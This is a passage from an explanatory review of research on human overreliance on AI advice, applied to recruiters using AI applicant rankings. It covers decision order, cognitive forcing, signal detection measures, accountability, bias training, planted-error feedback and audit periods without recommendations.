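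Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85% on average. Those who first answered without AI averaged 75% on their initial answers and 82% after seeing the analysis. The three-point gap between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

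This is evidence against assuming that people should always decide before seeing the AI's advice. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who relied on it early were mostly relying on good advice. Relying early on a weaker AI could lower their scores.

The trial also revealed a problem with asking for the human view first. The AI seems to have anchored on the physician's diagnoses, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where the physician had gone first, compared with 3% where the AI had gone first.

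When software calculates a hiring score from the applications alone, the recruiter's opinion doesn't influence the score. But a recruiter who tells a chatbot, "I'd invite these five, what do you think?" may get their own shortlist back as an apparent second opinion. The designer can prevent this by having the model rank the applicants before it receives the recruiter's choice, and revealing the ranking later.

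Cases took longer on average when the physician went first (688 seconds) than when the AI did (631 seconds). This difference became significant only after Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. All six came from the same group, so the remaining groups were no longer properly randomised.

### Settling the criteria before reading the applications

Before seeing the ranking, recruiters can also commit to what the job requires, without judging any applicant. *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions* (Bäckström and Björklund, 2017) tested this kind of preparation in two experiments without AI.

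Participants, again mostly students, picked the best four of 12 applicants for a supervisor's job at a furniture company. All 12 looked about equally competent overall, but some had strengths more relevant to the job. Some participants first did a job analysis, rating the importance of 32 aspects of the work, and the software then showed their scores on six criteria. Others did this and also used sliders to rate every applicant on these criteria while reading the CVs, and the software displayed each applicant's average.

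The table gives the quality of the chosen applicants, on a scale where random choice would give 2 and the best possible choice 3:

| Preparation | Quality: first / second experiment | Time reading CVs: first / second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Short job advertisement | 2.13 / not tested | 665 seconds / not tested |
| Full job description | 2.24 / 2.18 | 680 / 617 seconds |
| Job description and job analysis | not tested / 2.29 | not tested / 650 seconds |
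| Job analysis and ratings of every applicant | 2.40 / 2.53 | 1,116 / 1,476 seconds |

Each step improved the choices. The 2.53 in the last row partly reflects extra motivation, because the researchers warned participants in that group that they would have to repeat the whole task if they were careless.

However, the software displayed only the six criteria that Bäckström and Björklund had used to define a good applicant, so people who did the job analysis also learned which qualities would count. Employers aren't given the right criteria in advance. If a recruiter chooses the wrong ones, rating every applicant carefully on them will produce a consistent but poor shortlist.

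In the first experiment, rating applicants also added about 36 seconds per applicant compared with reading the full job description alone, which would add up to two hours for 200 applicants. The job analysis took at least nine minutes, but that time doesn't grow with the number of applicants, and the analysis did not significantly increase the time spent reading CVs.

For an AI-ranked list, the less demanding step of writing down the selection criteria before seeing the ranking looks more promising. A recruiter who has noted that a nursing licence is essential and a master's degree is optional can notice if the AI has given the degree more weight. Nobody appears to have tested whether this reduces overreliance on a ranking.

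### Cognitive forcing and its first major test

Asking users for a first choice before showing them the AI's advice is one form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes users think before they see or accept the advice. The idea came from medicine, where such steps include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people.

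Participants looked at photographs of meals. For each one, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others went through one of three forcing steps:

- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
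- They made their own choice first and could then update it.
- They waited 30 seconds while the screen said that the AI was processing the image.

The three steps did not differ significantly from each other, so the table combines them. It covers only the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
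| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance substantially, from 64% to 48%, but people still accepted nearly half of the wrong suggestions. People without AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong.

The overall success rate hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, the averages imply that people with a forcing step did slightly worse than the others when the AI was right (about 67% compared with 72%). The devil's-advocate design in *Beyond Recommender* had a similar drawback. An employer who mainly fears rare but serious mistakes might accept that tradeoff.

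Buçinca and colleagues also warn that people dislike the designs that work best, but the evidence for this is mixed. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64 out of 5), but their ratings of trust and preference were only slightly lower, and the differences weren't significant. Participants who liked and trusted the system more performed worse when it was wrong, but this doesn't show that the forcing steps were unpleasant, since people who miss a system's errors have little reason to distrust it.

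The researchers also tested whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort, a trait called need for cognition. On the full task of removing and replacing an ingredient, only people high in this trait did significantly better on meals where the AI was wrong. On the first half of the task, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The difference between the groups may therefore appear only when a task is hard.

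### What newer forcing experiments add

Later experiments suggest that the content of the forcing step matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people doing writing tasks with an AI that first drew up a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

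Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Adding the "what if" questions brought no further benefit and may have made things worse. But participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so a company that chose between the two exercises based on user feedback would have chosen the less effective one.

On a hiring dashboard, a question about assumptions might be, "What has the system assumed about this applicant's degree?" This points the recruiter to a fact they can check, whereas a 30-second wait leaves them to decide what to think about. This example extrapolates from writing to hiring, and the question only helps if the CV is open beside it.

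Designers can also give people part of the AI's reasoning and let them work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting short texts. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews such work, notes that partial solutions have outperformed no explanation but not the complete solution. If the software can quote the CV line behind a score, the designer has little reason to show only part of it.

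Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The steps were least effective for people low in need for cognition. *Who Does What?*, a review of language models' roles in decisions, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse and physicians had "alert fatigue", where people stop responding to frequent interruptions.

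Fatigue is a particular risk with long lists. A 30-second wait for each of 200 applicants adds 100 minutes, and by the fiftieth the recruiter may spend the wait reading email. Asking one question before the recruiter confirms the shortlist takes far less time. The question would be even more useful if it were about a specific doubt, such as the unread certificate, but it would come too late to change how the recruiter read the earlier profiles.

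### From a recommendation to evidence alone

Forcing steps delay or interrupt a recommendation. A designer can instead make the advice itself less directive:

| Form of advice | What the recruiter might read |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | "Invite applicant 12." |
| Options to consider | "Consider applicants 12, 31 and 47." |
| Options to avoid | "Applicants 8 and 90 are unlikely to suit the job." |
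| Evidence without a recommendation | "Applicant 12 has a nursing licence. No evidence of night shifts." |

In hypothesis-driven support, the user proposes a possible answer and the software helps examine the evidence for and against it. Its supporters expect people to keep their own standards of evidence when the screen shows no recommendation. To test this, researchers need separate measures of how well people distinguish good candidates from bad ones and how readily they say yes.

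### How equal accuracy can hide a different standard

Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, provides the two measures:

sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

In hiring, the hit rate, H, is the share of suitable applicants whom the recruiter invites, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of unsuitable applicants they invite. Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1. A higher d′ means that the recruiter is better at telling suitable from unsuitable applicants. A negative c means that the recruiter invites applicants readily, and a positive c means that they require more evidence first.

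Suppose Jonas and Karla each judge 100 applicants, of whom 50 are suitable:

| | Jonas | Karla |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants invited | 25 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Unsuitable applicants invited | 8 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 67 of 100 | 67 of 100 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0 − (−1) = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Criterion, c | −0.5 × (0 − 1) = 0.5 | −0.5 × (1 + 0) = −0.5 |

Jonas and Karla are equally accurate and equally good at telling suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. An employer who compared only their accuracy would miss that Jonas rejects 25 suitable people and invites 8 unsuitable ones, while Karla rejects 8 suitable people and invites 25 unsuitable ones.

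*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) used these measures in an experiment with 290 people. Participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. An AI was right 70% of the time. The five conditions were no AI, a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, and those tools without a recommendation.

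Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the conditions, but the criterion did. Compared with people who had no AI, it was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, 0.34 lower with an explanation and 0.21 lower with the exploration tools added. It did not change significantly for people who had the tools but no recommendation, so the recommendation, rather than the tools, seems to have lowered the criterion.

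People who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling themes from impostors, but their criterion did not differ. Benk and Miller conclude that the shift, which they call a "hidden bias", affects experts as much as novices.

Whether the shift is harmful depends on people's starting criterion. Benk and Miller's statistical model gives a baseline of 1.16, meaning that people rejected themes far too readily. If that figure reflects the group without AI, the recommendations moved people towards a neutral standard. People may also have weighed the evidence as before, since sometimes following an AI that recommends "yes" more often than they would have chosen it is enough to lower their criterion.

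The consequences of each error matter too. In Benk and Miller's motivating example, a forensic analyst with a lower criterion might accuse an innocent person. In a first screening of job applicants, a lower criterion mostly leads to some wasted interviews, while a higher one leads to rejecting suitable people whom nobody will look at again. An employer might therefore want recruiters to be more like Karla than Jonas.

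People took 48.5 seconds per puzzle with the tools alone and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. The same difference per applicant would add up to 65 minutes over 200 applicants.

### Physicians improved on poor recommendations

An experiment in late 2025 found a benefit from more directive advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied how 228 US critical care physicians treated sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Each physician read four to six written cases and chose among 14 to 16 treatments. Five experts had already rated every treatment without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating.

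The researchers chose complex cases, where their AI was weaker than usual. The AI ranked treatments by how often similar patients had died after receiving them. Each physician saw one form of advice and treated one case without AI.

| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
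| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, but not significantly better than those who saw options to consider. They also did far better than the recommendation itself. None of the three forms of advice differed significantly from no AI, although the single recommendation came close (p = 0.077).

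Sivaraman and colleagues attribute the result to what they call advice adaptation, in which physicians change the advice instead of accepting or ignoring it. The treatments formed a grid, with amounts of fluid along one side and drugs that raise blood pressure along the other. A physician could take the AI's suggestion on fluids but choose a different drug plan, one step away on the grid.

When the recommendation was poor, physicians with AI chose a treatment one step away from it in 38.8% of cases, compared with 25.5% for physicians without AI. When it was good, they did so in 21.3% of cases, compared with 48.7% for physicians without AI. The difference between these two shifts was large and significant, which suggests that physicians could often tell when a recommendation needed adjusting. When the advice was poor, treatments one step away were also far more likely to be optimal than those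 further away.

Physicians still relied on the AI too much in some cases. They chose the exact treatment it recommended 26.8% of the time, up from 8.0% without AI, and this increase did not depend significantly on whether the advice was good. Physicians who saw options to avoid sometimes rejected good treatments instead. When the AI warned against a good treatment, they chose it 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI.

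Physicians' comments may help explain why the formats differed. Seven wrote that the AI made them think harder about the patient, and five of those had seen a single recommendation. Several who saw multiple options found conflicting suggestions confusing, and 23 physicians said they would rather know what to do than what not to do. Only a minority of physicians made such comments, so the comments are more an illustration of the explanation than a test of it.

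The same research group had earlier proposed treating AI output as information for a person to reason with, rather than as a verdict to accept or reject. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), 25 physicians thought aloud while using several AI displays. Different pieces of information affected them differently, for example by helping to resolve a contradiction or bringing up an alternative.

### When less directive advice helps

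The sepsis experiment had no evidence-only condition, so it doesn't contradict Benk and Miller's. Telling a physician to avoid two treatments is still advice, but it narrows the choice less than a recommendation does, because 13 of the 15 treatments remain. On a hiring dashboard, ruling out two of 200 applicants leaves 198, so the recruiter is barely closer to a shortlist.

Warnings about which applicants to avoid would be more useful near the end of the process, when the recruiter has five names and the software flags one who lacks a required licence. The recruiter was about to invite that person and can check the warning in a minute. The warning would have to state its reason, or a misread licence could lead the recruiter to reject a good applicant, just as incorrect warnings steered physicians away from good treatments.

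Offering several options can make people less likely to stick with a default. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) gave 402 US physicians two cases, each with an existing treatment plan. The study did not involve AI. Physicians who saw one suitable alternative chose it in 44% of decisions, while those who saw two or more chose an alternative in 62%. An influential earlier study had instead found that an additional option made physicians more likely to keep the existing plan.

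Random choice could explain some of that increase. Someone choosing at random would leave the existing plan half the time when there was one alternative and two-thirds of the time when there were two. But random choice can't explain all the results, because going from two alternatives to four made no further difference. The share of women in the two groups, 58% and 41%, also differed more than random assignment would normally produce.

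If the result holds in hiring, showing two credible replacements beside a dashboard's preselected fifth applicant might weaken status quo bias, but it would not necessarily improve the choice. Altinger and colleagues made all the options about equally good, so switching could not lead their physicians to a much worse one. In the sepsis experiment, where many options were poor, physicians who saw several suggestions often picked one of them whether the advice was good or bad.

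Recruiters also have less room than physicians to adapt a recommendation. A physician can give slightly less fluid than recommended, but a recruiter can only accept or reject a recommended applicant. Recruiters can still adapt a shortlist, for example by keeping three of the AI's five names and replacing two. This is easier when a dashboard lets them swap individual names and shows why each one was included than when it offers a complete shortlist to accept or reject.

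Showing evidence without a recommendation makes most sense when the recruiter has relevant information that the AI lacks, and has time to use it. A hospital manager comparing the last two candidates for a ward may know how the team works, and a recommendation could lead them to give that knowledge less weight. With 200 unread applications, the same manager knows little about any applicant, and hiding the AI's recommendations would mostly remove a useful guide to where to start.

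Sivaraman and colleagues suggest varying the format by case. The software would show the most direct advice first, offer further options on request, and mark a case as complex when it rates several very different answers as plausible. On a recruiter's dashboard, most applicants could have a plain score, while one with an unusual career would have a note that the software could not reliably compare them with the others. The physicians in the experiment did not see such a marker, so its effect on their choices is unknown.

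## Warnings, responsibility and feedback on checking

An employer that buys ranking software may not be able to change its layout, but it can still warn recruiters about errors, train them, or monitor which profiles they open. These measures are meant to change how recruiters use the ranking without altering the ranking itself. Warnings are the easiest of the three to introduce, but recruiters can also ignore them most easily.

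### General warnings

In Graz, a warning about errors led people to open more detail but did not significantly improve their choices. Older research on automation also suggests that a warning isn't enough. Skitka, in *Automation*, reports an early experiment for NASA in which 80 students monitored gauges and a map in a simplified flight simulator. Half of them had an automated aid that told them when and how to respond. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave six wrong instructions, which the instruments contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of them, and only one student followed none.

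The students followed wrong instructions even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. On average, they estimated that its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Every student with the aid received the warning, so the experiment can't show how many wrong instructions they would have followed without the warning.

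A general warning doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong. If the AI is right about 95% of applicants, a recruiter who checks ten has a 60% chance of finding no errors (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). After a few vacancies like this, the recruiter may decide that checking is a waste of time and ignore the warning. The effort of correcting errors also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work.

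Warnings could do harm where people already use the AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

### Responsibility for the result or for the method

A statement that recruiters are responsible for the decision gives them a personal reason to check. The statement made no significant difference in Graz, but its effect may depend on what recruiters are held accountable for. Under outcome accountability, a manager judges the recruiter by the result, such as how well the new employee performs. Under process accountability, the manager judges how the recruiter reached the decision, for example by asking which lines of the CV justify each place on the shortlist. Sluga asks in *Hour of Judgment* which leads to more accurate decisions.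 The Graz researchers cite earlier work in favour of process accountability.

Outcome accountability is poorly suited to hiring because results take months to appear and the employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. Recruiters might also feel safer following the AI, since a bad hire is easier to defend if the software recommended it. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, discusses a similar worry about officials who expect punishment if they depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Whether recruiters feel this pressure would depend on how their managers react to mistakes.

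Process accountability fails when recruiters invent their reasons after choosing. Someone who picked five applicants by score can easily find a plausible sentence in each CV to justify the choice. A manager could make this harder by asking why the recruiter passed over a particular applicant.

Older automation experiments give mixed evidence that accountability reduces automation bias or improves performance. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found less automation bias among people who felt accountable for their performance or accuracy. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that accountability improved performance, according to a thesis by Wilkins. But *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues) found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulation had no significant effect. Pilots who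 said they felt accountable did better, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

Accountability for accuracy is close to outcome accountability, yet it seems to have helped in some of these experiments, possibly because anyone who compares the instruction with the gauge in a simulator like Skitka's gets the right answer. Wanting to be accurate then gives them enough reason to check. A recruiter, however, can read a CV thoroughly and still choose someone who turns out to be a poor hire.

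Some experiments may also exaggerate how much a responsibility statement could help at work. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that much automation bias comes from participants who have no incentive to review the AI's advice. Evidence for the bias was weaker or absent when experts did tasks resembling their own work. Recruiters already have something at stake, so telling them they are responsible may add little. Incentives are not a complete remedy either, because *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when people had an incentive to be accurate.

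*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, a registered experiment due to end in December 2027, tests whether accountability for an AI's errors changes how people use its demand forecasts. Guidance currently goes further than the evidence supports. For example, *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) recommends "strong regimes of accountability" to stop people from deferring to a system's output.

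### Bias training and a racially biased AI

Employers also use training to make staff aware of their own stereotypes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether a common exercise of this kind changes how people choose with a racially biased AI. They analysed data from 528 people in the United States who screened applicants for 16 occupations. Eight were well-paid jobs that the researchers class as high-status, such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and eight were low-paid jobs, such as housekeeper and usher.

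For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three applicants to interview. Four applicants were about equally qualified, two of them White and two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant). The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded trials in which participants chose that applicant. All the applicants had male names, and the CVs indicated race through names and memberships of student and cultural associations.

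Participants first screened one set of applicants without AI. They then screened three more sets, in random order, with simulated AI recommendations that had no racial preference, a moderate one or a severe one. Wilson and colleagues took the strength of the moderate preference from tests of three real language models. Some participants saw recommendations with the racial preferences reversed. After exclusions, 1,526 screening decisions remained.

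Every valid selection contained either two White applicants and one other, or the reverse. The table compares the share of the AI's recommendations that favoured White applicants with how often participants chose a White majority, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model:

| AI's preference | High-status jobs: AI / participants | Low-status jobs: AI / participants |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – / 49% | – / 41% |
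| None | 50% / 49% | 50% / 54% |
| Moderate, for White applicants | 74% / 75% | 77% / 70% |
| Severe, for White applicants | 100% / 90% | 100% / 85% |
| Moderate, for the other group | 26% / 25% | 24% / 23% |
| Severe, for the other group | 0% / 9% | 0% / 14% |

Participants followed the AI closely, whichever group it favoured. Their choices differed significantly from its recommendations only when its preference was severe, and even then they mostly favoured the same group. The trial without AI always came first, so practice could have affected comparisons with it, but the results with a neutral AI were similar.

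The 90% figure is easy to misread because a selection with a White majority still includes one applicant from the other group. If p is the chance of a White majority, each White applicant's chance of selection is (1 + p) / 2. For high-status jobs, severe bias in favour of White applicants raised this chance from 75% to 95% and lowered each other applicant's chance from 75% to 55%.

The four suitable applicants were about equally good, so following the AI did not mean choosing less qualified people. It was also a quick way to decide whom to leave out. People might resist more if the AI recommended someone clearly weaker. But equal qualifications make the bias hard to catch, because reading the CVs more carefully would not reveal it. An unbiased system that picked two of the four at random would pick both White applicants one time in six, so the unfairness becomes clear only when someone compares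 recommendations across many vacancies.

The training exercise was an implicit association test, which takes about five minutes and measures how strongly people associate race with status by timing how fast they sort words and pictures. Participants who took it before screening were about 13 percentage points more likely than those who took it afterwards to favour Black or Hispanic applicants for high-status jobs, and about 13 points less likely to favour Asian applicants for low-status ones. The overall interaction between job status and the order of the two tasks was significant (p = 0.006), but none of the individual comparisons was.

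Wilson and colleagues suggest that the test makes people more resilient to AI bias. Their results don't establish this, because the significant interaction did not involve the AI's recommendations. The test may have shifted people's choices away from stereotypes whatever the AI recommended. That would offset the bias of an AI that favours White applicants for high-status jobs, but add to the bias of an AI that favours the other group.

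Neither people's scores on the test nor their hiring experience helped predict their choices. As in Skitka's experiment, having a low opinion of the AI did little to stop people from following it. When the AI recommended only non-White applicants for high-status jobs, people who rated its recommendations as poor were still 45 percentage points less likely to choose a White majority than they were without AI.

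### Experiencing the system's errors

Seeing a system fail may be more convincing than reading that it can. The main evidence comes from experiments in Berlin that long predate current AI. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) analysed 23 engineering students supervising a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and proposed a diagnosis. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, about half of them also experienced two faults that the aid did not report, and an experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

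In the test that followed, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed the first unreported fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced such failures. For the second, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students who had only been warned seem to have learned more from one real failure than from the warning.

The lesson did not carry over to a different kind of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, and the share was almost the same in both groups. Bahner and colleagues describe the reverse pattern in an earlier experiment. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later ones more thoroughly but did not look harder for unreported faults.

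In hiring, ranking a good applicant 140th is like failing to report a fault, and ranking a poor applicant third is like giving a wrong diagnosis. A recruiter who has seen the AI misread an internship may check the top of the list more carefully but still never look at the bottom.

Experience helped more when the later error was of the same kind. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 88 students an aid that made a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half had already seen one wrong diagnosis at the start. Of these 44 students, 2 (4.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44 (20.4%). In the longer, two-hour sessions, students who had seen the early wrong diagnosis checked 97% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, while the others checked 92%.

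Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. A few people in the later experiment still followed the wrong diagnosis, which is compatible with that conclusion, but the experiment suggests that experience can make such mistakes much rarer. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect would last for a recruiter who goes months without noticing an error.

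### Planted errors with feedback

Employers can't rely on real mistakes for training, because recruiters may never find out about them. The Graz researchers proposed planting errors that the system then points out. In the Berlin training, the researchers had also planned the aid's failures.

An employer could build practice lists from fictitious applicants and plant errors in them, such as a misread internship near the top and an unreadable certificate near the bottom. After a recruiter submits a shortlist, the software would show the evidence behind each error they missed. Since the students in Berlin learned to look only for the kind of error they had seen, the practice lists should include every kind that worries the employer.

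Planted errors also let the employer measure overreliance, because the employer knows which recommendations are wrong. But a precise estimate requires many planted errors. If a recruiter catches 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 44% to 97%.

The main risk is that recruiters lose trust in correct output. Suppose the AI is wrong about 5% of real applicants but 30% of those in the practice lists. A recruiter who expects the same error rate at work will doubt too many correct scores. In Lijo's model, overestimating the error rate mostly wasted time, because checking revealed the truth. A suspicious recruiter might instead reject a good applicant over an ambiguous line in a CV. The feedback should also cover correct recommendations that the recruiter wrongly overrode, and the employer should share any estimate it has of the AI's error rate on real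 applicants. Another risk is that recruiters learn to recognise the fictitious applicants and check only those.

### Summaries of the search and displays of unopened profiles

Software can also give feedback while people are still searching. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) tested an assistant that summarises what people have found so far. In the main experiment, 54 people each made three choices between two invented options. Each option had 25 hidden facts, which participants revealed one at a time by clicking. They lost 3 points for each fact they revealed and earned 50 for choosing the better option. The most important facts came first in one choice and after a smaller, early peak in importance in another, while the third presented facts in random order.

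One group had no assistant. The other two could type notes and ask a language model to summarise them. One of these groups got "gist" summaries, which gave the main point, and the other got "verbatim" summaries, which kept the details. The assistant followed each summary with a question about the person's priorities or what they still needed to know.

People with the assistant revealed about nine more facts per choice and picked the better option about 18 percentage points more often. The benefit was greatest when the facts came in random order, especially with gist summaries. Quan and Chin also associate gist summaries with less unnecessary searching, but the evidence is weak. People stopped within the study's optimal range in 44% of choices with gist summaries and 42% with verbatim ones (p = 0.88).

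Participants also seem to have spent more points on the extra search than they gained from better choices. They spent about 28 points on additional facts, while an 18-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning 50 points is worth 9 points on average. They could earn more by naming the most important facts, which may have covered part of the difference. The assistant combined notes, summaries and questions, so the experiment can't show which of these led people to search more.

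Quan and Chin's assistant summarised what people had already found. A coverage display would instead show recruiters what they have left to check, with a message such as "You have opened 14 of 200 profiles, none below rank 30." This could prompt them to look further down the list, but they could also raise the count by opening profiles without reading them.

The Berlin experiments show that clicks can be a misleading measure of checking. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. In the second, 11 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 5 of them had opened every necessary reading. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had opened, which the researchers call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. Judged by clicks alone, these 16 students would have seemed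 thorough. In the first experiment, students who noticed the error had spent longer on the contradictory readings, so reading time may be a better measure of checking. However, a recruiter can leave a profile open while doing something else.

A simple count of unopened profiles also doesn't show recruiters which ones are most worth opening, so it gives them less guidance than a flag on the unread certificate at rank 140.

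### Why more checking can leave the selection worse

Opening a profile improves the selection only if the recruiter notices an error and corrects it. Checking can also lead recruiters to overrule the AI when it is right. Suppose the AI makes the right recommendation for 180 of 200 applicants. A recruiter corrects 6 of the 20 errors and overrules 3 of the right recommendations, which leaves 183 correct decisions. After a warning, the recruiter checks more, corrects 10 errors and overrules 9 right recommendations. Overreliance, the share of AI errors the recruiter accepts, falls from 70% to 50%, but the number of correct decisions also falls, from 183 to 181.

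An employer that counted clicks or corrected errors would consider the warning a success. To find out whether selection improved, it needs a separate judgement of the applicants, such as ratings from experts who have not seen the AI's scores. It should also assign the warning to recruiters at random, because careful recruiters may both check more and choose better.

### Periods without recommendations

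Malin and colleagues suggest regularly switching off the recommendations. This changes behaviour most directly, because recruiters can't follow a ranking they don't see. It is harder to tell whether they use the AI better once the recommendations are switched back on.

In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 students supervised the life-support system, most of them with one of three aids, and then everyone worked without one. Students whose aid had also carried out the necessary actions did not get better at stabilising the system themselves, while those with less automated aids did. All groups kept improving at diagnosing faults. By analogy, recruiters who read CVs alongside a ranking may keep their skills, while those who only approve finished shortlists may lose them. The experiment removed the aid once, at the end, so it doesn't show whether regular breaks from an aid make people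 check more afterwards.

Breaks from the AI ranking add a lot of reading time when lists are long. If recruiters otherwise read only the AI's top 20 of 200 profiles, hiding the ranking for one vacancy in ten and reading all 200 profiles for it raises the total reading time for ten vacancies from 10 hours to 19. Recruiters who don't have the extra nine hours will probably read the first few dozen applications and stop, which replaces the AI's errors with position bias.

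The breaks could still be useful for auditing. If an employer hid the recommendations for randomly chosen vacancies, it could compare who reached the shortlist with and without them. Over enough vacancies, the comparison could reveal a racial bias like the one in Wilson and colleagues' experiment, which a recruiter looking at one list would be unlikely to notice.
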